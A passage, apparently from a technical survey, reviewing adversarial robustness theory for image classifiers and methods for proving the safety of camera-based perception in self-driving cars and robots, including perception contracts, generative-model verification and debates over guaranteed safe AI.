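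Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with over 90% confidence, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. The images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and in about 250 for the most robust of 18 networks. By the same measure, natural images of one class vary in about 10. They conclude that robustness requires shrinking the regions of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. However, the correlation between robustness and fewer directions may be partly a product of the measurement. If a fragile network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, the images are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction.

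### Accuracy against robustness

Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for some tasks, a robust classifier must be less accurate on unaltered inputs than a non-robust one can be. In one such task, each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (±1) in 95% of cases, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.023 times the label. Together, the weak features predict the label with 99% accuracy.

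An attacker who may change each feature by 0.047 can reverse the averages of all the weak ones. If the strong feature is right, the attacked input then looks like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. Its output must agree with the weak features on at least four fifths of them. Under attack, it is therefore wrong at least four fifths of the time when the strong feature is right, and its accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

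The proof works because the attack makes the two classes overlap. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that this doesn't happen in standard image datasets, where images of different classes are more than twice the usual attack radius apart. Let ε be that radius, and suppose x′ is within ε of an image x, while every image of another class is more than 2ε from x. Then x′ is closer to x than to any of those images, so a rule that picks the class of the nearest image classifies x′ correctly. A classifier can therefore, in principle, be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on the dataset at that radius.

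Using this rule would require knowing all the images in advance, including those it will be applied to later. The separation holds for the collected photographs, but not necessarily for everything a camera might record. The distant pedestrian at night, who differs from the road by five grey levels, violates this separation at a radius of 8/255.

In practice, robust networks lose accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. Where the architectures matched exactly, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100, and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7% accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. Because the classes are separated, these losses probably reflect current training methods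 and data more than any unavoidable trade-off.

### The law of robustness

Another possibility is that the networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n noisy labels better than the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least roughly

√( n · d / p )

A function can fit the data with about n parameters, but fitting it smoothly takes about n · d. Their main assumption is that the inputs concentrate like points on a sphere. For inputs of typical length 1, every function with Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

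P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d · t² / (2c · L²) )

for some constant c. The proof then takes three steps, here for labels of ±1 chosen at random:

1. Fix one function f before seeing the data. Since f stays close to its average almost everywhere, it can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another. One of the two has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. To fit all n labels, f has to hit that rare region many times, which has a probability of about exp(−n · d/L²).
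3. A family with p parameters behaves like a finite one of size about exp(p). By the union bound, some member is likely to fit only if p is at least about n · d/L².

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke multiply 14 million images by an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. They estimate that good robust models would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this discussion highly speculative, and the effective dimension is its weakest part. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to about 6 × 10⁸ parameters.

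The estimate also assumes far more robustness than today's certificates offer, because an L of about 1 corresponds to radii comparable to the size of the whole cloud of images. ImageNet pictures are typically at an ℓ2 distance of about 100 from the average picture, so a radius of 1 requires an L of about 100. Even with all 150,528 pixel values as the dimension, n · d/L² is then about 2 × 10⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms. LipNeXt has ten times as many weights but certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, so a lack of parameters in this sense doesn't explain its failures.

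The assumption of isoperimetry is also essential. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general distributions, on the order of n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to common classification losses and a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution. For 14 million images and 20 dimensions, n^(1/d) is only about 2.3.

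### What scaling has achieved

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how the robustness of adversarial training grows with scale. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss under attack with

A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and E the loss that remains at infinite scale. The formula also adjusts for the quality of the artificial images. With good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate.

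Following these fits, they trained a network on 500 million images that classified 73.7% of test images correctly under attack at 8/255, and 93.7% without an attack. Schmidt's 2018 network, trained on the original 50,000 images, had an accuracy of 47% under attack. More data and larger networks therefore help a great deal, but the fits predict that accuracy under attack will plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, compared with more than 10²¹ operations for a network of that year.

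The newest CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison also date from 2024. The best has the same architecture as Bartoldson's and reaches 75.3% accuracy under attack. These figures come from attacks, so they are only upper limits on true robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger language models aren't consistently more robust.

To test whether the plateau is a property of the task, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. They labelled about 64% of these correctly. If people labelled all the other images correctly, human accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or turned it into a different one. Excluding these invalid images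 raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The agreement between the plateau and the human score is suggestive, but the human score comes from only three people and depends on an untested assumption about 7,371 images. The attacks also targeted the network, so they don't measure how well people would do against attacks on human vision. The 90% figure is not a mathematical ceiling either. The benchmark counts the original label as correct whatever the altered image looks like, so a classifier that always kept that label could score above any human. The separation of image classes implies that such a classifier exists, although it would be undesirable.

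### Which limits bind

At the radii in use, geometry, class overlap and model size don't seem to limit networks' robustness, since certificates or measurements contradict the theorems' premises or leave plenty of room for improvement. The shortage of data does limit it, as the rise from 47% to 74% suggests, and so does the computation that training requires. An extrapolated 10³⁰ operations would be equally consistent with a true computational barrier and with a poor algorithm that someone will replace. Requiring proof imposes a further limit, since at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 the best networks keep about 75% accuracy under known attacks, while the best certified accuracy is about 40%.

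A theorem that settled the question for cameras would have to be based on a property of photographs that a team can measure on a sample. Proving that there is a barrier would require showing that every learner limited to n images and T operations has a worst-case error above a stated number, counting only altered images that still show the original object. Proving that there is no barrier would require a specific algorithm that, for practical values of n and T, provably returns a classifier for images of 921,600 colour values that is nearly as accurate under every change of up to 2/255 as the best ordinary network is without an attack. Either proof would also need to establish how robust a classifier of photographs can be. Human vision so far provides only an informal argument about that limit.

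## Specifying correct perception

The guarantees in the previous sections take the correct label as given. None of them contains a definition of a pedestrian.

### The argument from missing specifications

One can argue from this gap that nobody will ever prove a perception system correct:

1. Proving a program correct requires a formal specification of what it should do.
2. A pedestrian detector receives only pixel values, so its specification must be a formula over pixels that holds for exactly those frames that show a pedestrian.
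3. Nobody has such a formula.
4. Therefore nobody can prove that a pedestrian detector is correct.

Bensalem and colleagues accept much of this. They think ultra-high reliability is possible for conventional software because it has specifications, but unlikely for learned models, partly because those models lack them.

Three difficult frames show where the argument holds and where it fails:

- A person stands behind a parked van, and only one shoe is visible. People labelling the frame may disagree about it. If the person takes a step back, the frame contains no trace of them and looks exactly like a frame of an empty street.
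- A life-size poster of a person hangs at a bus stop. If the print is good and the lighting matches, a camera may record the same pixels as it would from a real person. A moving car can tell them apart over several frames, because the parts of a solid body shift relative to each other, but one frame may not be enough.
- A shop window reflects someone on the opposite pavement. The person is real but isn't where the frame seems to show them. Whether "pedestrian" is the right answer depends on what the car does with it.

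The hidden person and the poster strengthen the third premise, since no such formula can exist if two streets with different right answers produce the same frame. But they also undermine the second premise. Whether someone is standing in the road is a fact about the street, so a specification can describe the street instead of the pixels. For example, it could require the answer "pedestrian" whenever a human body is in the car's lane within 40 metres and at least half of it is in the camera's line of sight. The poster is not a body, the reflected person is not in the lane, and the shoe is less than half of a person. Someone could check each condition with a tape measure.

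The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, but a proof now has to relate what is in the street to the pixels. The main approaches do this with labelled data, limits on measurement error, a model of the camera, or known geometry.

### Labels as the specification

Bensalem and colleagues cite the slogan "data is the new specification". They note that the requirement for object detection usually becomes a threshold on the error rate. A held-out test can establish that a detector meets the threshold, but this guarantees only agreement with the people who labelled the frames.

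To turn this into a bound on the network's errors about the street, a team must add the labels' error rate. If the network is wrong about the street, either it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. With a disagreement rate of at most 1.18% and a label error rate of at most 2%, the true error rate is therefore at most about 3.2%. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't reduce the 2%. A labeller who sees only the frame with the poster may make the same mistake as the network, and the test then counts the network's answer as correct. To measure label errors, the team needs evidence from outside the frame, such as staged scenes, a laser scanner or later frames of the same video.

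Disagreement between labellers also limits how low a detector's measured error can be. If seven out of ten labellers see a pedestrian in the frame with the shoe and three don't, any answer contradicts a randomly chosen labeller at least 30% of the time. If 5% of frames are like this, no detector can have a measured error below 1.5%. Bensalem and colleagues count this as Bayes error, which training can't reduce but better data collection can.

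An average error rate is also hard to use in a proof about the whole car. Missing a pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred may be harmless if the misses are scattered, but fatal if they all occur in the last second before a collision.

### Control with a learned error limit

Some perception modules estimate a quantity, such as the car's position in its lane. Their specification is simple, because the estimate should be close to a true value that someone can measure independently. The difficulty is proving a limit on the error, and proving that the car is safe despite errors of that size.

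Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, did this for a vehicle that steers by camera images. They assume that the vehicle's motion follows known linear equations and that its state, meaning its position and velocity, determines the image. Nobody needs to know how the state produces the image, but the perception error must change gradually as the state changes. If the error is at most R₀ at the training positions and grows by at most S for each metre away from them, then

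perception error ≤ R₀ + S · (distance from the nearest training position)

This limit is useful only while the vehicle stays near the training positions, and perception errors can push it away. Let ρ be the vehicle's largest distance from those positions when perception is perfect, and let φ be the largest deviation that the controller can produce from a perception error of one metre. Then

distance from the nearest training position ≤ ρ + φ · (largest perception error)

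Substituting the second inequality into the first gives, as long as S · φ is less than 1,

largest perception error ≤ (R₀ + S · ρ) / (1 − S · φ)

The theorem as printed omits the factor S before ρ, but its proof leads to this version. If R₀ is 0.1 m, S is 0.5, ρ is 0.2 m and φ is 1, the perception error never exceeds 0.4 m and the vehicle stays within 0.6 m of the training positions. The proof also requires the limit S to hold out to that distance. With φ = 2 there is no bound, because each error could lead to a deviation that causes an equally large new error.

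Dean and colleagues therefore add a limit on φ when they design the controller. They also prove that for some systems this condition can't be relaxed, because whenever it fails, there is a perception error with slope S that makes the vehicle unstable.

S has to be estimated from data. The team samples densely around each training position, takes the steepest slope it observes and adds a margin. The number of samples depends on the dimension of the state, not the number of pixels. At ten steps per dimension, a two-dimensional state needs about 100 samples around each training position, and a six-dimensional one needs a million. The margin also depends on the theorem's assumption about how sharply the error can change between samples, which can't be proved from the samples.

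The experiments used 800 × 600 pixel images from the CARLA driving simulator and modelled the vehicle as a point that the controller accelerates in two dimensions. Controllers designed with the extra condition stayed near the training data in 200 runs, whereas standard controllers drifted away until perception failed.

The assumption of gradual change suits a fixed road in constant light. It fails when a person steps out from behind a van, because a small movement then changes the correct answer from "nobody" to "somebody". Dean and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their methods, which matches visual features with stored images, may violate the assumption when the matching fails.

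### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois works with more general limits, which can vary with the state and don't require linear motion. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a rule M that assigns each true state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs. The contract has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the perception module's output lies in M(x).
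- Correctness: the system remains safe even if an adversary replaces the perception module and returns any value in M(x) at each step.

A larger M makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder to prove. Engineers can prove correctness with standard methods because it involves only the controller and the equations of motion. Only conformance involves the network, and the team tests it by running the network on sampled states and environments, without analysing the network's internals.

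Li and colleagues apply this to an aircraft that uses a camera to estimate its position and orientation as it approaches a runway from 2,300 metres away, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. Their algorithm fits a contract to samples and tries to prove the system safe. If this fails, it narrows the range of starting states or lighting conditions and tries again, until it finds a proof or a counterexample. They found that a low sun could make the landing unsafe. This is useful even without a full guarantee, because it identifies conditions in which pilots shouldn't rely on the camera.

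The statistical step is weaker than the proof that follows it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the share of outputs that conform, and about 23,000 samples keep the margin within one percentage point at 99% confidence. But the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so the inequality applies only if the team tests the finished contract on new samples. More seriously, the safety proof requires the output to conform at every step. If 99% of outputs conform, a 40-second landing with ten estimates a second would include about four violations.

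*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses contracts while the vehicle is driving. Because the vehicle's true state is unknown during driving, the method works backwards from the perception module's output y to the set of states that could have produced it. It then picks the most dangerous of these states, and the controller acts as if the vehicle were in that state.

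Their theorem guarantees safety if this set always contains the true state, and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. The second condition is plausible for braking behind another car. It fails in their example, where danger is the distance from the centre of the lane. A car at the left edge has to steer right, which would take a car at the right edge out of its lane.

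Miao and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane. They combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them with rain and fog, to make 54 scenarios. A neural network with random weights learned the sets of possible states from 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs.

| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
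|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Learned perception | 9 |
| Learned perception with correction | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. These took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car did not become safe by just stopping. In the other 12 scenarios, the set of possible states did not always contain the true one. On test data, it contained the true state for 91.2% of outputs, so the theorem's premise failed for the other 8.8%. The 33 scenarios are therefore good experimental evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't guarantee their safety.

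### Verification with generated images

Another way to relate a physical scene to its pixels is to train a second network to generate the image the camera would capture. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) does this for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway. A perception network takes images from a wing-mounted camera and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. A simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle.

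The image generator receives the true position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. Its output goes directly into the perception network. The combined network has only four inputs, so verifiers can handle it:

1. The team divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, a verifier computed limits on the steering angle over every image that the generator can draw there.
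3. From these limits and the equations of motion, the team computed which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step by step.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. If the error is at most 10 degrees, the computed range of possible states shrinks to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards.

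As with generated fog, the proof covers only images that the generator can draw. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and excluded part of its range where its images had visible faults. To test its coverage, they measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. The distance is generally not zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the training images. Extending the proof to small norm balls around the generated images would help cover the training images, but not images with another aircraft on the runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) points out that the verified system also used grey images of 8 × 16 pixels instead of the original 200 × 360 colour images, and a smaller network instead of the original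 generator.

The same paper introduced a second task, emergency braking, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. Cai, Fan and Bak divided the starting distances and speeds, up to 60 metres and 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) resolved the cells that Cai, Fan and Bak had left undecided for grey images, and reported the first results for the colour version at the full rate of 20 braking decisions a second. Both use frames of 32 × 32 pixels.

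| Images | Verification by | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions probably have little to do with perception. From roughly 32% of the starting states, even full braking, at about 7.9 m/s² in this benchmark, can't prevent a crash.

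For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used a new kind of generator with only 29,000 weights. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a reader can tell which conditions the proof covers. It reproduced unseen simulator frames more faithfully than a generator 130 times its size. The proof required a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's, because networks with attention are still hard to verify. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to the camera it replaces.

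The braking proof doesn't require a definition of an obstacle, because every generated scene contains an obstacle at a known distance. A similar proof for pedestrians would require a generator that can produce images of everyone who might step into the road, in any clothing and posture. The definition of a pedestrian would then be implicit in the generator's weights, and the proof would not cover anyone whose image the generator can't produce.

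### Known geometry

For some tasks, physics relates the world to the measurements. If engineers have an exact model of a satellite, the laws of perspective determine where each of its corners appears in an image for any pose (position and orientation). The correct pose is the one that would put the corners where they appear in the observed image.

In practice, software first matches features in the image with points on the model, and many of these matches are wrong. The second step looks for the pose that fits the correct matches and ignores the rest. A common way to do this is to minimise

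sum over all matches of min( (distance between predicted and observed point)², c )

The cap c stops a wrong match from dominating the sum. It also makes the problem NP-hard, and fast methods can return a badly wrong pose without warning.

In *Certifiably Optimal Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception*, Yang and Carlone (2021) compute a certificate along with the pose. They rewrite the task as a polynomial optimisation problem, then relax it to a convex problem, which a computer can solve reliably. The relaxed problem permits more solutions than the original, so its minimum can't be higher than the original minimum. If a candidate pose reaches this lower limit, no pose fits better. Otherwise, the gap limits how far from optimal the candidate can be.

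In experiments, the method found and certified the best fit even when 60% to 90% of the matches were wrong, depending on the task. It handled problems with around 100 measurements but was much too slow for real-time use.

The certificate proves that the pose fits the matches best, not that it is the true pose. If most matches are wrong in a consistent way, the best fit is wrong too. A billboard with a photograph of a car could produce matches that agree perfectly on the pose of a car that isn't there. Proving that the best fit is the true pose requires a minimum number of correct matches, which the learned matching software does not guarantee.

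Yang and Carlone also estimate the pose and shape of objects from a known category, such as different models of vehicle. The matching software must still find the right features first, and the geometric step doesn't prove that the object belongs to the category. Geometry can't easily supply that proof for pedestrians, because a person may crouch, carry an umbrella or sit in a wheelchair, and a shop mannequin is shaped like a person.

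### Conformal limits for robot navigation

A robot that only has to avoid collisions doesn't need to categorise objects, only to know which parts of a room are occupied. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei et al., 2024) uses this to give a four-legged robot a statistical guarantee. An existing detector draws boxes around the obstacles it finds, and conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge them.

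The calibration examples are about 400 whole rooms in which the true positions of all obstacles are known. A room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the detector's boxes cover every obstacle, wherever the robot looks from. If the detector misses a chair, the other boxes have to grow until they cover it. The usual conformal procedure picks an enlargement that is sufficient in a new room with probability at least 1 − ε. If the planner never collides when its map is right, the robot's collision probability is at most ε.

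Using the worst position in each room avoids a problem that averaging over positions would create. Larger boxes change the robot's route, so it sees obstacles from new positions that calibration on the original route doesn't cover. In 100 new simulated rooms, a version that averaged over positions exceeded the permitted miss rate at every setting tested, while the worst-case version stayed within it. Strictly, the proof covers only a fixed sample of positions, because checking all of them is impossible.

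This specification also handles the three difficult frames fairly well. A poster occupies no space beyond the wall it hangs on. A reflection may produce a phantom box, but the robot only has to take a detour around it. The robot treats areas it can't see as unknown and stays out of them.

The guarantee assumes that obstacles don't move and that new rooms come from the same distribution as the calibration rooms. With 400 calibration rooms and 99% confidence, the lowest upper limit on collision probability that the method can guarantee is about 1.1%. Guaranteeing a limit of one in 100,000 would take about 460,000 rooms. A car also needs to classify obstacles, because a pedestrian at the kerb may walk into the road and a litter bin won't.

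### What a complete proof would need

A complete proof for the pedestrian camera would start from a contract specifying which people the detector must report, given their distance and how much of them is visible, and how accurately it must locate them. The contract would allow the detector to miss hidden people. One theorem would have to show that a car whose detector meets this contract never hits anyone it could have avoided, including a hidden person who steps out at walking speed. Existing methods can prove statements of this kind for simple vehicles.

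The harder theorem would have to show that the real detector satisfies the contract throughout a drive, with a stated probability of failure per drive instead of per frame. The proof could use a generator, if someone proves that every frame the real camera can record under stated conditions lies within a small distance of one the generator can produce. It could also use a limit on how quickly perception errors grow, if someone justifies that limit on real roads, including at moments when people come into view. Either proof would have to hold for people who look unlike anyone in the data.

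## Proposals for guarantees about whole systems

A proof about a pedestrian detector is useful only as part of a proof about the whole car that also covers its brakes, its controller and other road users. Several groups have proposed general ways to build such whole-system proofs, some of them for AI systems far more capable than one that drives a car. Each proposal needs information about the system's surroundings, so each makes assumptions about perception.

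### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use this name for a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

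The guarantee can be a proof that violations never happen, or an upper limit on their probability. The definition also allows an estimate that only converges to such a limit as computing time grows. This is much weaker, because the estimate's error may be unknown when the computation stops.

Each component has a scale of levels, of which these are examples:

| Component | Lowest level | Intermediate level | Highest level |
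|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks define some terms | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated search for failures, guided by the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

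Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above. The emergency-braking proof in the previous section would reach level 9 for its verifier and level 3 for its hand-written specification. But its world model is close to level 1, a trained black-box simulator, because a trained network generates the camera images.

Their own driving example specifies the whole car's behaviour with a ranked set of rules, so it doesn't need a formal definition of correct object detection. The world model covers a stated set of scenarios, including the weather and other road users. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup controller takes over if they don't.

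Nobody can predict what a particular pedestrian will do, so the world model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them. This avoids the need to model anyone's mind, but the car has to drive more cautiously. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 7.9 m/s² stops in about 1.3 seconds. In that time, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.9 metres, and someone running at 5 metres per second covers 6.3 metres. If the set includes runners, the car has to slow down on almost any street with people on the pavement.

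World models will sometimes be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification within the model meets it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Strictly, ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. At ten decisions a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ guarantees only a 2.7% chance of an hour without errors. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Demonstrating such a small ε by observation would take three billion hours, the same time as testing the car directly.

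For the pedestrian camera, the most doubtful part of the model is how a street turns into pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that designers might model sensors at level 5, with no assumptions about the world. This may be feasible for the camera's electronics. But a proof with no assumptions about the link between the street and the camera's frames would have to hold even if the camera always showed an empty road, and in that case only a stationary car would be safe.

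### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that the only way to guarantee safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts at any task) is to build it so that it provably satisfies human requirements. In their view, people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely, and can demand a safety proof for each action even from an AI that nobody understands.

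The claim is nearly true by definition if read narrowly, since only a proof guarantees anything in the strict sense. The disputed premise is that the physical and social world can be modelled precisely.

The plan starts with simple hardware, including sensors, that provably meets its specification and reveals tampering. For a camera, such a proof could show that the pixel values record the light that reached the lens, but not whether that light came from a person or a life-size poster of one.

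### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects no strong guarantees of this kind in the near term, for five reasons:

1. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that it would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so 80% would remain even if verification removed all of that.
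2. The most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
3. A model also needs accurate data about the initial state. Google researchers took years to map a millionth of one human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.
4. AI is likely to help with proving theorems long before it helps much with modelling and measurement.
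5. Someone who receives a proof can't easily check that it describes the machine in front of them.

The third objection is the most serious for a car, because measuring the initial state is the task of perception. A proof of safe braking starts from everyone's position, which the car can measure only through its sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues propose inferring initial conditions from data, with conservative allowances for uncertainty, but this inference is subject to all the statistical limits on perception.

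Some of the other objections are weaker. Dickson assumes the proposals promise a failure rate of zero, but the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows guarantees that only limit the probability of failure. A proof also doesn't need a precise simulation if a cautious set of possible behaviours is enough. One commenter on Dickson's essay says the DNA proposal was narrower than the essay suggests, and cites machines that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose screening any sequence for its risk of harmful use, with a model that relates molecular structure to disease. Dickson's second objection applies to that proposal. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what such proposals ask for to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

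More generally, the proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument doesn't help with a pedestrian detector, because a detector can miss someone without making any plans.

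Both sides agree that the assumptions matter, and much of the dispute is about what to call the result. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has suggested calling it provable safety "modulo assumptions". That phrase would prompt the car's buyer to ask which assumptions about the camera the proof relies on.

### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA has tried to put guaranteed safe AI into practice with a £59 million programme, which Dalrymple originally directed. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams that were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for applications.

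In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the capabilities the programme had meant to develop. ARIA therefore cancelled its own machine-learning work and moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" has become less likely.

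ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its web page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second call for applications that combine software with physical processes, though the first projects continue. One of these has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports no results on perception there.

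ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason, so the change doesn't confirm Dickson's objections. But it moves the programme to a field where those objections matter less. A program is a formal object, and its specification can be one too, so a proof can relate them without relying on a camera. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, a formally verified core for operating systems, which withstood sustained attacks by testers when it ran on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. She also lists Dickson's fifth problem, whether a proof applies to the system in question, among the open challenges.

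### Statistical guarantees in two steps

Bensalem and colleagues hold that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components. Taken literally, this is too strong, because held-out tests and verifiers can prove some guarantees, but it is fair for systems in an open environment.

Their alternative is a verification method with two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the whole system to find dangerous interactions between its parts, then analyse the learned components in detail. Statistical guarantees for the components should then combine into one for the system. Because they don't expect any network to be reliable enough alone, they pair it with a monitor:

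1. Record the network's internal features on inputs with known answers.
2. Group similar inputs and draw a box around the features of each group. A box is positive if the network's answers there were right, and negative if they were wrong.
3. In use, accept an answer if the input's features fall into a positive box and reject it if they fall into a negative one. Treat other inputs as uncertain.

The known examples in a box give an upper limit on the error rate in that box, and a second calculation estimates how often new inputs land in the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two results to future work.

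The union bound gives a simple version. If the limits for all the positive boxes hold at once, the share of inputs with a wrong but accepted answer can't exceed the highest of those limits. For 1,000 positive boxes, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence overall, each box needs about 985 fresh examples without a mistake, or nearly a million in total. An ordinary held-out test needs only about 300 to establish the same limit for the monitored system as a whole. The extra data provides a separate limit for each kind of scene, which is useful if perception and control tend to fail in the same scenes. But each limit still applies only to an average error rate, so an attacker can get past the monitor with a misclassified frame whose features fall into a positive box.

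Regulators already approve cars without a guarantee of this kind. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives the car under set conditions while the driver stays ready to take over. The framework combines systems engineering and risk analysis with Bayesian and other statistical methods, and aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

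### Guards around an untrusted learner

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider guaranteed safe AI speculative. Critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and engineers justify claims of such reliability by understanding the design almost completely. Nobody understands a trained network that well, so Bloomfield and Rushby trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour during operation and step in if necessary.

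If a guard knows the true distance and speed of everything nearby, a short conventional program can work out whether the car can still stop. But a guard depends on sensors, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for self-driving cars are hard to build without using machine learning to perceive other vehicles. They suggest reducing the trust placed in such guards through diverse designs, several layers of protection, explanations, and "micro-ODDs". An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, and a micro-ODD is a very narrow one. The car still has to recognise which set of conditions it is in, which may itself require perception.

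Like redundant detectors, a learned guard and the network it checks may fail together, for example in fog. Measuring how often both fail takes as long as testing the whole system.

A guard can do better if its task is easier than the network's. Like the indoor robot in the previous section, it could avoid obstacles without classifying them. A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, so a guard could use one to brake whenever something solid is within stopping distance. The proof would depend on how glass, spray and dark clothing reflect light, which engineers can measure. However, such a guard might brake hard for a plastic bag on a motorway.

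*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) finds a noticeable gap in research on checking perception during a drive, and points out that automotive safety standards assume complete requirements specifications.

### Answers that come with a proof

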